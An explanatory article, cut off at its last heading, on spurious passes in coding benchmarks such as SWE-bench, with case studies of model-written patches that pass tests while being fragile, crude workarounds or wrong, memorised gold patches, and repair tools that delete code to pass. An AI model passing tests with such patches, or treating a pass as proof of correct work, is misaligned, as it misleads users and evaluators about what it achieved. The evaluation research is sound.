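# Spurious success in coding benchmarks: when a patch passes the tests by luck or by a crude workaround

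## How a benchmark decides that a patch works

A coding benchmark is a fixed collection of programming tasks with an automatic way of marking the answers. Companies that build language models (AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and code) run each new model on such collections and publish the share of tasks it solved. Buyers, journalists and forecasters treat that share as a measure of how well the model can program. The best known benchmark is *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which is built from real faults in real software. A model answers a SWE-bench task with a patch, meaning a set of edits to an existing codebase, and the patch counts as a success if it passes a fixed set of tests, without anyone having to read it. A spurious success is a pass that does not show what people take it to show about the patch or the model that wrote it.

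### How SWE-bench turns a bug report into a task

Open-source projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, keep public lists of issues, which are written reports of bugs or missing features. To resolve an issue, a programmer submits a set of proposed edits called a pull request, and the project's maintainers merge it if they accept it. Careful programmers also include tests, short programs that call the code with a known input and compare the result with the expected one. An issue and a pull request with tests therefore provide a problem, a reference answer and a way to check other answers.

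Jimenez and colleagues collected about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files, which left 11,407 candidates. They then ran each candidate's tests on the code with and without the human fix, and dropped any candidate that failed to install or run, or that had no test go from failing to passing. That produced 2,294 tasks.

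Running the tests before and after the human fix, called the gold patch, also sorts them into two groups. Fail-to-pass tests fail before the fix and pass after it, so they check that the issue is gone. Pass-to-pass tests pass both times and check that nothing else broke. The median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests but only one fail-to-pass test. Only 40% of tasks have two or more fail-to-pass tests, so in most tasks a single test decides whether the issue counts as resolved. The pass-to-pass tests are also limited, because they come only from the test files that the original pull request touched and not from the project's whole test suite.

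The model receives the text of the issue and the repository (the project's complete set of files) as it was before the fix. It does not receive the gold patch or the tests that will grade its answer. In the 2023 experiments, each model got the issue and a selection of files, then wrote one patch in a single attempt without running any code. In current practice, the model works as an agent, as in the setup described on the *SWE-bench Verified* page of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The model runs commands, reads and edits files, looks at the output and continues over many turns. Epoch AI cuts off network access and deletes the project's version history from after the issue, because a model could otherwise look up the human solution.

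### One task from issue to verdict

xarray is a Python library for labelled tables of numbers in several dimensions. One of its users reported that when Python displays a grouped dataset, the first line of the output ends in a stray space. This was harmless in itself, but the user's team ran an automatic formatting checker on its code, and the space caused trouble there. The report showed the faulty output and did not name the function that produced it.

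Jimenez and colleagues gave this issue to SWE-Llama 13b, a model they had trained for the purpose, along with the file that the human fix had edited. The model had to work out that Python builds the displayed text in a method called `__repr__`, find the space in that method's text template, and delete it. Its patch was identical to the gold patch.

A script marks the patch. It resets the project to the commit just before the human fix, activates an environment with the right versions of Python and the required libraries, and installs the project. It then adds the test files from the original pull request, applies the model's patch (with one attempt at repair if the patch file is malformed) and runs the tests. Finally, it looks up every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test in the log. The xarray task has ten fail-to-pass tests, which are two test functions run on different inputs, and 16 pass-to-pass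 tests. All 26 passed, so the task counted as resolved. If any had failed or been missing from the log, the task would have counted as a failure.

This all-or-nothing rule throws away a good deal of information, as the same researchers showed when they sorted 1,078 patches by Claude 2, a model from the company Anthropic, more finely:

| What the tests registered | Patches |
|---|---|
| Issue resolved, nothing broken | 110 |
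| Issue resolved, something else broken | 26 |
| Issue partly resolved, nothing broken | 15 |
| Issue partly resolved, something else broken | 20 |
| No progress, nothing broken | 471 |
| No progress, something broken | 436 |

Only the first row counts toward the score. The table lists five kinds of failure but only one kind of success, and it doesn't distinguish careful fixes among the 110 from those that happened to pass the tests.

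### What a passing patch can be

When OpenAI released a cleaned-up version of the benchmark, it wrote in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) that if the fail-to-pass tests pass, "this means the edit solves the issue". That inference does not always hold. Jimenez and colleagues had themselves warned that running tests is not enough to guarantee reliable code. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, add that a patch can pass and still introduce bugs that no existing test covers, in which case the published scores are too high.

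A small invented function makes the possibilities concrete. It is supposed to count the words in a text:

```python
def count_words(text):
    return len(text.split(" "))
```

The function cuts the text at every single space and counts the pieces. An issue reports that "red fox", typed with two spaces between the words, gives 3 instead of 2. The cause is that cutting at both spaces leaves an empty piece between them, and the function counts that piece as a word. Suppose the one fail-to-pass test checks exactly this example. Here are two patches that pass it:

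```python
return len(text.split(" ")) - text.count("  ")   # subtract one per double space
return len(text.split())                         # cut at any run of whitespace
```

Each is a *plausible patch*, which means only that it passes the benchmark's tests. A *correct patch* behaves as the project intends on all relevant inputs, tested or not. The subtraction is not correct, because it gives 3 when there are three spaces between the words, while `split()` still gives 2. The subtraction is also a *symptom patch*, which stops the reported failure but leaves its cause in place. The function still produces empty pieces and then subtracts to compensate for them. The version with `split()` never produces them. It is a *principled patch*, a correct patch that removes the cause, so it would also pass reasonable tests that nobody wrote.

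A third programmer might go through the text character by character and add one to the count whenever a new word begins. This loop is correct and principled too, but it takes half a dozen lines to do what Python already does in one call. *Idiomatic code* uses the language's and the project's own functions, structure and conventions. The loop isn't idiomatic, so a maintainer might well send it back even though it passes the tests.

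The phrase "as the project intends" matters in the definition of a correct patch. For example, `split()` also separates words at tabs and line breaks, which the original function did not do. That could be an improvement or a new bug, depending on what the project counts as a word, and the issue doesn't define this. Real issues often leave such gaps, so some patches can't be judged correct or incorrect until a maintainer clarifies the intended behavior.

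### A bad patch and a bad inference

People call a pass "spurious" either because the patch is unsound or because the pass doesn't justify concluding that the model can do this kind of work. Reviewers can settle whether a patch is sound from the code and the project's intentions, by reading the edit or running further tests, regardless of who wrote it. Whether the pass is good evidence about the model depends on things outside the code, such as what the model saw in training and what help it had. For example, Brand and Denain cite a rise from 62.3% to 70.2% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 just from customizing the scaffold, the program around a model that supplies its tools and instructions.

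The tasks also cover a narrower range than "this kind of work" suggests. In SWE-bench Verified, the 500-task version that OpenAI released, reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of the tasks and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. Nearly half of the tasks come from the web framework Django.

The soundness of the patch and the ability of the model can come apart, which gives four cases.

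A sound patch can be good evidence of ability. The xarray patch nearly is, because it removes the cause of the bug and the model had to infer which function to change. But the researchers had given the model the right file. SWE-Llama 13b resolved 3.97% of all tasks when it was given the right files and 0.70% when a keyword search chose them. The xarray pass is therefore some evidence that the model can make a small edit, but very little evidence that it can find where to make one.

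A sound patch can also show next to nothing about ability, because the model may have remembered it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) includes a striking example. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, prompted with little more than the identification number of a Django task, reproduced the change at the heart of the gold patch. The fix replaces one end-of-text marker in a search pattern with a stricter one, so that a username can no longer end in a line break. The code is perfectly good, and Django's maintainers had merged it years before. Submitted in a benchmark run, it would show that the model knows Django's history. (OpenAI got this answer by asking for it outright, which proves that the memory is there and not that any particular scored run drew on it.)

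A capable model can also submit a fragile patch. For example, it might submit the subtraction for `count_words`, then promptly write `split()` when told that texts may contain any number of spaces. The model was able to write the better fix all along, but stopped at the first edit that handled the reported example. A maintainer would be right to reject the patch, but it doesn't show that the model cannot fix such bugs.

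Finally, the patch and the inference can both be bad. A model that doesn't understand the problem can change something nearby and happen to pass the single fail-to-pass test. Jimenez and colleagues already called one of their passes "lucky" and doubted that the patch would stay correct, and not get in the way, as the software changed.

The two faults need different remedies. More thorough tests would catch the subtraction but not the remembered Django fix. Tasks written after a model's training ended would rule out the remembered fix, but a patch like the subtraction could still pass.

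### Where the scores stand

In October 2023 the best model on the full SWE-bench was Claude 2, which resolved 1.96% of the tasks when a keyword search supplied the files. OpenAI suspected that many of the unresolved tasks were unfair, and in 2024 it paid for a review in which 93 software developers examined 1,699 tasks, with three developers assigned to each. OpenAI then selected 500 of the tasks that passed the review to form SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o, its leading model at the time, scored 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 16% on the original benchmark.

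The review looked mainly for problems that would make a valid solution fail. Developers graded each task on whether the issue was clear enough and on whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI gave them no scale for rating whether the tests were so easy to satisfy that an invalid solution would pass. They could report that only in a free-text field for other major problems. The name "Verified" therefore fairly describes the protection against undeserved failures but overstates the protection against undeserved passes.

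Scores rose and then clustered near the top. The best published result went from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before 23 February 2026. On that date, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark, citing faulty tests and models that had seen the solutions in training. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached 93.9% that spring. These figures come from different task sets and scaffolds, so they are not directly comparable, but the upward trend is clear. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

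OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, with harder tasks from a wider range of projects. According to Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, an article accepted by *Communications of the ACM*, the top score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026 after finding about 30% of those tasks broken. Ganhotra wants every published score to come with an audit trail that includes the results of manual review, the checks for leaked solutions and the unstated requirements in the tests. The marking rule has not changed since 2023. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page, a task is resolved when the fail-to-pass tests pass and the pass-to-pass tests still do, so a pass on this benchmark, too, shows that a patch is plausible but not that it is correct.

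## The first examples, and what later versions of the software did to them

Jimenez and colleagues read 11 model-written patches by hand to learn more than they could from the scores, and they called one of the passes "lucky." Six of the patches had failed their tests and five had passed. The projects behind those five have had years of releases since then, so it is now possible to check some of the researchers' doubts against later versions of the code.

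The five patches came from Claude 2 and SWE-Llama 13b, two 2023 models that were given the files the human fix had edited. With that help, the models produced 201 passing patches between them, so these five are a small, hand-picked sample. They show how a passing patch can go wrong, but not how often, and today's agents may go wrong in other ways.

### Primitive code and greedy fixes

The researchers noticed that the models wrote "primitive" Python, building things from basic operations when the project or one of its libraries already had a function for the job. The models were also "greedy", solving exactly the problem in the issue and paying little attention to the project's style or the rest of the code. Human programmers often also improved the structure of the code, which the researchers thought helped prevent future problems.

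The greedy approach is easiest to see in the patches that failed. Astropy, a library for astronomers, reads a file format in which commands such as `READ SERR` may be in capitals or small letters, but its code recognised only capitals. A user asked for it to accept both. Claude 2 changed the search pattern for these commands to small letters, so the code now recognised `read serr` but not `READ SERR`. The gold patch made Python ignore case when matching. Astropy's existing tests used capitals, so Claude 2's patch failed them.

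Claude 2 wrote an odder patch for pylint, a program that checks Python code for mistakes. Users complained that pylint reported circular imports (two files that each load the other) even where a programmer had marked one of the imports as needed only for type checking. The gold patch changed the check. Claude 2 left the check as it was and added an import marked this way to pylint's own source code, as a user of pylint might do in their own project.

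Tests catch a greedy patch when at least one uses an input the patch's author ignored. For the five patches that passed, either no test used such an input or the narrow fix was good enough.

### How much shorter the patches were

Jimenez and colleagues also report that model-written patches were less than half as long as human ones, at 30.1 lines against 74.5. That comparison is not like with like. The 30.1 lines are the average for ChatGPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on the tasks where its patch could at least be applied to the code. The 74.5 lines are the average for every gold patch in the benchmark, including those for tasks where ChatGPT-3.5 produced nothing usable. The same paper has matched figures, which compare each model with the gold patches for the same tasks:

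| Model | Patches that could be applied (model / gold, lines) | All patches (model / gold, lines) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19.6 / 44.1 | 27.2 / 61.6 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 30.1 / 39.6 | 42.0 / 44.5 |
| GPT-4 | 20.9 / 33.6 | 22.4 / 50.3 |
| SWE-Llama 13b | 17.6 / 37.8 | 68.9 / 61.5 |
| SWE-Llama 7b | 16.7 / 40.2 | 78.9 / 65.1 |

ChatGPT-3.5's usable patches were about three quarters as long as the human patches for the same tasks, and only Claude 2 and the two SWE-Llama models produced patches less than half as long. These lengths include the unchanged lines that a patch file prints around each edit. If only added and removed lines are counted, the gap is wider, and every model falls below half (Claude 2 changed 6.1 lines on average, and the humans changed 17.8).

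The models' usable patches were smaller than the human ones, but the right-hand column suggests that malformed patches explain part of the difference. When every patch is counted, the SWE-Llama models' patches were longer on average than the human ones, but the long ones tended to be malformed and could not be applied. Most of the patches that could be applied failed their tests, so the averages are a poor guide to the length of passing patches. A short patch is also not necessarily a bad one, since the model's xarray fix was exactly as short as the human fix.

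### The patch that the researchers called lucky

Requests is a Python library for fetching web pages and sending data to web servers. Every message it sends has a method, such as GET for fetching or POST for sending. In 2013 a Python 2.7 user reported that uploading a file worked when the method was written as `'POST'` but crashed when it was written as `u'POST'`.

The cause is how Python 2 handles its two kinds of string: `str`, which holds raw bytes, and `unicode`, which holds characters. When a program joins the two, Python 2 converts the bytes into characters as if they were ASCII, a code with only 128 characters. The `u` in front of `'POST'` made it a Unicode string, which turned the whole header of the message into Unicode. The conversion failed when Requests appended the file the user was uploading, a compiled program full of non-ASCII bytes.

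The remedy is to turn the method name into an ordinary `str` before building the message. The gold patch and SWE-Llama 13b's patch both do that:

```python
method = builtin_str(method)           # gold patch, in Session.request
method=str(request.method).upper(),    # SWE-Llama 13b, in Session.prepare_request
```

The model's patch passed all six fail-to-pass tests and all 75 pass-to-pass tests, but Jimenez and colleagues still thought it was lucky. They thought a reviewer would probably dislike a bare `str` where the rest of the project uses `builtin_str`. They also wrote that `builtin_str` handles string formatting cases that the issue did not mention, so they questioned whether the model's version was "robust to future issues".

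The second reason doesn't survive a look at the definition of `builtin_str`, which is in a small file called `compat.py`. The maintainers of Requests describe its purpose as smoothing over differences in imports between Python 2 and Python 3. In a copy of the file from the Python 2 years, headed *pythoncompat*, the relevant lines come down to this:

```python
if is_py2:
    builtin_str = str    # keep a name for the ordinary string type
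    str = unicode        # from here on, str means Unicode
elif is_py3:
    builtin_str = str
```

`builtin_str` is a second name for Python's own `str`. The project needs it because some of its files import the redefined `str` from `compat.py`, and in those files a bare `str(...)` produces Unicode on Python 2. If SWE-Llama 13b had written its line in one of those files, the bug would have remained.

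The model wrote the line in `sessions.py`, though, and in a version of Requests from shortly after the fix, that file imports `builtin_str` and not the redefined `str`. The two patches therefore call the same function. The model was arguably still lucky in a narrower sense, because nothing indicates that it accounted for what `str` meant there. But the file it received included the import list, and a programmer who read that list could reasonably have written the same line. One advantage of the gold patch is that it would keep working if someone later imported the redefined `str` into `sessions.py`.

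There are better reasons to discount this pass. The user who reported the bug had correctly guessed the cause and quoted the line of code responsible, so the model had little left to find. Most of the tests also seem unrelated to the bug. Jimenez and colleagues name five of the six fail-to-pass tests, and the names refer to logins, cookies, encodings and redirects, not Unicode method names. One of them fetches a page through a redirect and checks the final address. A brief fault in the web service that these tests contact could have made them fail before the fix and pass after it. The sixth test may well be the one written for this bug, in which case it was the only one that checked whether the patch had solved the problem.

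### What happened to Requests afterwards

Requests began to accept Unicode method names on Python 2.6 and 2.7 in version 2.1.0, in December 2013, according to the release history on the library's *Community Updates* page. That entry matches the gold patch. The rest of the history can be used to test the gold line on inputs that its author did not have in mind.

One such input is a method name given as bytes on Python 3, written `b'GET'`. Calling `str` on it returns text that includes the letter b and the quotation marks, rather than decoding it to `GET`, so the server would receive a method that doesn't exist. In a comment reproduced by Snyk, a software security company, the library's developers warn against blindly calling `str` on web addresses for this reason, but the gold line does the same with method names.

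Version 2.5.0, released in December 2014, fixed a crash with a "custom method parameter", under the number 2317. Supermodel Tools' *test_encoded_methods()*, a documentation page for the library's code, shows a test from the project that cites issue 2316 and sends a request with the method `b"GET"`. The neighbouring numbers and common subject make it very likely that the test and the fix belong together, and that the gold line was what needed fixing. It is less clear that the gold patch made anything worse, since bytes may not have worked on Python 3 before it either. The model's line has the same defect because it calls the same function, so the idiomatic version was no more robust here than the primitive one.

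A second episode favours the model's patch. Most programs call `Session.request`, which builds a request object and passes it to `prepare_request`. Some programs build the object themselves and call `prepare_request` directly, so they bypass the gold line. The model had put its conversion inside `prepare_request`, which runs in both cases. Requests 2.8.1, released in October 2015, restored support for Unicode method names on Python 2 in programs that prepare their own requests. Version 2.8.0 had broken this a week earlier.

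The project now has a test for that route, listed on Supermodel Tools' *test_unicode_method_name_with_request_object()*, which requires `prepare_request` to return the method name as an ordinary string. The model's line guarantees this, unlike the gold line alone, and would probably have prevented the trouble with 2.8.0 for programs that use `prepare_request`. The gold patch is not to blame for a fault that appeared nearly two years later, but SWE-Llama 13b, by skill or by chance, chose the more useful place for the conversion.

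### A check for Booleans in scikit-learn

The researchers' doubts are better supported for a patch they criticised more mildly. `HuberRegressor`, part of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, fits a straight line to data in a way that a few extreme values cannot distort much. It crashed when given a table of Boolean (true/false) values. The user expected it to convert them to decimal numbers, as the library's ordinary `LinearRegression` does.

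The `fit` method already passed its input to `check_X_y`, scikit-learn's own function for checking data, and that function can also convert the data to a requested type. The gold patch just adds the request to the existing call. Claude 2 left the call alone and gave `HuberRegressor` a new method of its own, which `fit` then calls on the table `X`. The method comes down to this:

```python
if X.dtype == np.bool:          # is this a table of Booleans?
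    X = X.astype(np.float64)    # then convert it to decimal numbers
```

The patch passed the one fail-to-pass test and all nine pass-to-pass tests. Jimenez and colleagues judged it correct but less efficient than the gold patch, and thought it might introduce inconsistencies in style and organisation.

The weak point was `np.bool`. `np` stands for NumPy, the library for numerical tables that scikit-learn is built on, and `np.bool` was another name for Python's own `bool`. NumPy 1.20 deprecated several such names, meaning they still worked but produced a warning. In NumPy 1.24, using `np.bool` became an error.

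If Claude 2's line had still been there, every call to `fit` would have failed under NumPy 1.24, including calls on ordinary decimal numbers that had worked before the patch. The line was meant to handle Boolean tables, a rare kind of input, but Python has to look up `np.bool` before it can compare anything with it, whatever the table contains.

No test written at the time could have revealed this, because `np.bool` still worked. By the definition of a correct patch, Claude 2's patch was correct when it passed and would have become incorrect when NumPy changed. The request to `check_X_y` doesn't have to test for Booleans by name, so this change could not break it. It also leaves the conversion to code shared across the library, which maintainers have to repair only once when NumPy changes.

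### Three inputs to matplotlib

The next example has no such sequel, and it is questionable whether the gold patch was better at all. The `subplots` function in matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, draws several charts side by side. Its arguments `sharex` and `sharey` determine whether the charts use the same scale on an axis, and they accept True, False, "all", "row", "col" or "none". A user complained that 1 and 0, which Python programmers often write for True and False, caused an error.

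Claude 2 and the human programmer each changed the condition that decides when to translate the argument into a word:

```python
if isinstance(sharex, bool) or sharex == 1 or sharex == 0:   # Claude 2
if not isinstance(sharex, str):                              # gold patch
    sharex = "all" if sharex else "none"                     # same in both
```

Claude 2 added the two values from the issue to the condition. The gold patch translates anything that isn't text, and it uses Python's general rule that zero and empty values count as false and nearly everything else counts as true. Jimenez and colleagues credited the gold patch with more awareness of future problems. Following three inputs through the code gives a more even result:

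| Value of `sharex` | Original code | Claude 2's patch | Gold patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| `1` | error | shared axes | shared axes |
| `None` | error | error | separate axes |
| `2` | error | error | shared axes |

The gold patch seems to handle `None` better, because Python programmers commonly pass `None` to mean "nothing here", and separate axes are a sensible reading of that. Claude 2's patch seems to handle `2` better, because sharing an axis "2" has no defined meaning and the number is probably a typo. The gold patch silently accepts `2`, as it would a non-empty list or any other object passed by mistake. Whether a library should reject strange input or try to interpret it is a matter of policy, and the issue asked only about 1 and 0.

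The gold patch also deletes a warning meant for people who typed `subplots(1, 2, 1)` when they wanted a different function, `subplot`, and so passed the final 1 as `sharex`. A comment in the code recommended removing the warning once callers had to write the argument's name, which the function's first line in the same patch already requires. The human programmer was therefore doing a cleanup that someone had planned earlier. Claude 2 left the warning in, although its version also changes a 1 to "all" before the code reaches the warning.

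The researchers also praised the gold patch for adding True and False to the list of accepted values near the end of the function. The code has already translated both into words by that point, so neither can reach the list. The addition improves the error message but doesn't change which values the function accepts.

### A Django patch that is arguably cleaner

Forms on Django's built-in administration page can have buttons such as "Save", "Save and continue editing" and "Save and add another". Programmers could hide the first two by setting a variable to False, and someone filed an issue requesting the same option for the third. The code already checked a list of conditions, such as whether the user may add entries, to determine whether to show that button.

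SWE-Llama 13b added the new variable as another condition in the existing list. The gold patch instead moves the whole list into a separate variable, `can_save_and_add_another`, adds the condition there, and uses that variable where the list used to be. The model's patch passed both fail-to-pass tests and all three pass-to-pass tests. Jimenez and colleagues called it "arguably more efficient and cleaner" but found the gold patch more consistent with the surrounding code.

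Both remarks are fair. The neighbouring button already had a variable named `can_save_and_continue`, so the human version puts the two rules side by side in the same form, which helps the next person who edits the page. It doesn't obviously change how the button behaves for users, and a maintainer who prefers small changes could reasonably choose the model's version.

### Whether idiomatic code lasts longer

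These cases only weakly support the idea that idiomatic code is robust. In scikit-learn, using the project's own function would have avoided a serious failure later. In Requests, the project's own name for `str` had the same defect as `str` itself, and the human programmer had put the conversion in the less useful place. The matplotlib and Django patches differ in policy and layout, and no later release is known to have favoured either version. Establishing a general rule would require experiments that apply later changes to many patches, good and bad.

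Even the scikit-learn patch would have failed only if nobody had changed the line before NumPy 1.24, which is unlikely in a busy project. From NumPy 1.20 onwards, the line would have produced a warning, and NumPy's developers advised replacing `np.bool` with `bool`, which behaves identically. A maintainer who searched the code for the old names would have repaired Claude 2's patch by deleting `np.`, perhaps without noticing what the method was for.

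The human-written gold line in Requests has not survived in its original form either. A later Python 2 version of `sessions.py` and the current version both import a helper called `to_native_string` instead of `builtin_str`. Requests dropped Python 2.7 in June 2022, and since then the difference between the two kinds of string that caused the original crash has not mattered to the library.

Much of a patch's apparent robustness therefore comes from people who keep repairing the code around it. An idiomatic patch makes this work easier, because a maintainer can correct a shared function once but has to find and correct private methods like Claude 2's one at a time. An unmaintained script gets no such repairs, so if it contains `np.bool`, it stops working when someone installs NumPy 1.24.

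## Tests that accept a wrong patch

The five passing patches in the last section all handled the reported problem, and the researchers were mostly concerned about future problems. Other patches pass the tests but are wrong from the start. A test covers only the inputs its author chose, so a patch can pass and still fail on other inputs that users enter.

In the `count_words` example, even a function that always returns 2 would pass the one fail-to-pass test. The pass-to-pass tests would probably catch that function, but they would miss the subtraction patch unless one of them contained three spaces in a row.

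Developers wrote each of SWE-bench's tests to confirm one particular fix, but the benchmark uses them to judge patches by many other authors, who make different mistakes. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of gap that result. In the first, no test runs the code that the patch affects. In the second, the tests run that code but don't check the behaviour that is wrong. A tool that lists which lines the tests ran can reveal the first kind of gap but not the second.

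### Repair programs that deleted code

Researchers ran into this problem long before language models wrote patches. Early *automated program repair* tools generated many candidate edits to a faulty program, ran the tests on each, and kept one that passed. GenProg, a well-known example, favoured variants that passed more tests. Its developers reported that it fixed 55 of 105 bugs from eight open-source projects.

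Qi, Long and colleagues rechecked those patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015). For 37 of the 55 bugs, none of the patches produced the right output even on the benchmark's own tests. Some test scripts had checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, the usual signal for a normal finish, and ignored what it printed. The other 18 bugs had a plausible patch, but only 2 of them had a correct one.

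GenProg often produced several patches for the same bug, and 104 of its 110 plausible patches amounted to deleting functionality. A patch that deletes code can pass the tests if that code caused the failure and no other test depends on it. Some of the deletions removed useful features or created security holes. Qi and colleagues then built a program called Kali that could only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 bugs and correct patches for 3, more than GenProg on both counts.

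They also reran GenProg on the bugs it had patched incorrectly, this time with tests that exposed the bad patches. GenProg produced no patches at all, so the better tests eliminated the incorrect patches without helping it find correct ones.

GenProg searched for patches using the same tests that its developers then used to judge them. Smith, Barr and colleagues argued in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015) that this setup cannot distinguish a correct patch from one that *overfits*, meaning it fits those tests but not the wider requirement. They therefore judged patches to small programs with a second, independent set of tests. When a program already passed most of its tests, the repair tools were as likely to break tests as to fix them. Novice programmers also overfitted, and the tools did no worse.

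Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, examined how many correct patches two newer repair programs, SPR and Prophet, could find for 69 of the same bugs (the other 36 turned out to be deliberate changes to the software). For 45 bugs, the programs could not have produced a correct patch however long they searched, and for 15 of the remaining 24 there was at most one. Plausible but wrong patches were typically hundreds of times more common than correct ones, and sometimes a thousand times.

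The exception was PHP, a programming language whose test suite was at least ten times larger than any other project's in the benchmark. For PHP, plausible patches outnumbered correct ones by only tens to one. Long and Rinard also found that letting the programs try more kinds of edit often led them to fewer correct patches. The wider range included correct patches for more bugs, but it also took more testing time and added wrong patches that passed the tests before a correct one was tried.

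They concluded that a repair program needs information beyond the tests. Prophet had learned from past human fixes which edits tend to be good, and for 15 bugs the first passing patch it found was correct. Language models have learned from far more human code, which is probably a large part of why they do so much better than GenProg.

SWE-bench hides its grading tests, so language models cannot fit a patch to them directly, but they can still overfit to tests they write themselves. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on 449 tasks in which patches that passed model-written tests were then run against hidden ones. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the model-written tests, and 50 of those failed the hidden tests. After a round of revision guided by the model-written tests, 251 patches passed them, and 64 of those failed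 the hidden tests. The revision raised the number of patches that passed the model-written tests by 22, but the number that also passed the hidden tests rose by only 8.

### Running the rest of the project's tests

SWE-bench leaves out most of a project's test files when it checks a patch. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) measured what this misses. They ran every available test file in each project on all 877 passing patches from three agents, CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands, on SWE-bench Verified.

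Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) broke at least one test that the gold patch passed. For instance, CodeStory changed how Django encodes session data, and an existing test in another file showed that Django's decoding function could no longer read the result. Wang and colleagues repeated the relevant tests 20 times on the gold patch to rule out tests that fail at random. They also ignored failures that concerned only coding conventions, such as trailing spaces, although maintainers may object to those.

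Counting the 68 patches as failures lowers the agents' scores by 4.5 percentage points on average. These errors are easy to catch because the tests already exist, but finding mistakes that no existing test covers takes more work.

### How PatchDiff looks for a difference

Wang and colleagues observed that a wrong patch must behave differently from the gold patch on some input. Their tool, PatchDiff, searches for such an input by asking GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model, to write tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. Its procedure has five steps.

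1. PatchDiff skips any patch that is identical to the gold patch apart from comments. It applies the remaining patch and the gold patch to separate copies of the project.
2. It runs the project's tests on both copies and records *call traces*, which list the functions that called one another on the way from a test to the edited code. The first function in a trace that isn't part of a test becomes a *target function*. If a test calls `summarise`, which calls an edited `count_words`, the target is `summarise`. Developers already test this function directly, so they probably have definite expectations of it.
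3. It selects up to ten targets, preferring those with the fewest calls between them and the edited code. For each, it gives the model both patches, the relevant code and an example trace from each copy. The model compares the patches and writes ten candidate test files.
4. If tests fail on both copies, the model gets up to two chances to repair them so that they pass with the gold patch.
5. PatchDiff throws out tests that reach the edited code by some route other than a target function. It runs the others 20 times on each copy, and keeps a test only if it passes all 20 times with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

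People then have to decide what each difference means. PatchDiff itself doesn't label a patch as wrong.

A bug in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, shows why such a test is useful. SymPy can be told not to simplify expressions, with a setting called `evaluate(False)`. A user who created the point (1, 2) under this setting got an error saying that imaginary coordinates are not permitted, although neither number is imaginary. In the benchmark this task is sympy-22714. Leaving out a check that each coordinate is a number, the code before and after the two patches comes down to this:

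```python
if any(im(a) for a in coords): raise ValueError                    # before
if evaluate and any(im(a) for a in coords): raise ValueError       # CodeStory
if any(im(a).is_zero is False for a in coords): raise ValueError   # gold patch
```

The function `im` gives the imaginary part of a number. With simplification switched off, it returned something that Python counts as true even when the imaginary part was zero, so SymPy rejected points with real coordinates, such as (1, 2). The gold patch checks whether the imaginary part is known to be nonzero. CodeStory's patch skips the check whenever simplification is off. Both patches let the user create (1, 2) and passed the benchmark's tests.

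PatchDiff's test tried to create a point whose first coordinate is the imaginary unit, again with simplification off. The gold patch correctly raised the error, but CodeStory's patch created the invalid point. A reviewer with only the two patches would have needed to look up how `im` and `is_zero` work to see this. The test makes the problem obvious and could be reused in the benchmark to check other agents' patches.

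### A different patch is not always a wrong one

PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). Running all the developers' tests had missed 215 of these. If every difference were an error, the agents' scores would fall by 17.3 points on average, but many of the differences are harmless or impossible to judge.

Wang and colleagues examined a sample of 77 of the 260 patches, using the issue, the code and the test results. They judged 22 (28.6%) to be certainly incorrect and 4 to be correct, and could not decide about the other 51. Half of the 22 incorrect patches broke something unrelated to the issue, as CodeStory's SymPy patch did. Six fixed only some of the cases that the issue described, three made unnecessary harmful changes, and two contained plain programming errors. One of these tried to catch a type of error that the code had never defined, and passed because no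 test reached that line.

The undecided cases mostly concern details that the issue doesn't specify. In one matplotlib task, a user could not save a figure to a file because Python cannot save the canvas on which the figure appears. CodeStory's patch removes the canvas before saving and leaves it empty after loading, which is a common way to handle such objects. With the gold patch, the canvas is still available after loading, but the issue doesn't specify whether it should be.

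Even experienced reviewers disagree about patches. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 35 professional developers judged 189 machine-written patches, with five developers judging each patch. All five agreed on only 118.

Only 4 of the 77 differences in the sample came from a change that the model had left out, which doesn't fit well with the last section's account of "greedy" models, whose patches did too little. Most often, in 36 cases, both patches changed the same behaviour in different ways. In another 21, the model's patch did something that the gold patch did not.

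To estimate the error rate among all passing patches, Wang and colleagues assumed that their sample was representative. At the sample's error rate of 28.6%, about 74 of the 260 differing patches would be wrong. Another 23 patches had failed the developers' tests, although PatchDiff found no difference. Together, these two groups make up about 11.0% of the 877 passing patches. SWE-Bench+, an earlier manual review, found a similar rate of 12.75% among 251 patches from a GPT-4 agent, according to *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026).

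Wang and colleagues give two figures for how much this inflates the agents' scores, 6.2 percentage points in the abstract and 6.4 in the body. The 6.4 figure fits their other numbers, because the agents passed 58.5% of tasks on average and 11.0% of 58.5 is 6.4. The undecided patches create more uncertainty, because the researchers count them as correct in the estimate. Counting them all as wrong would raise the error rate from 11% to about 31%.

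### Adding tests and scoring the agents again

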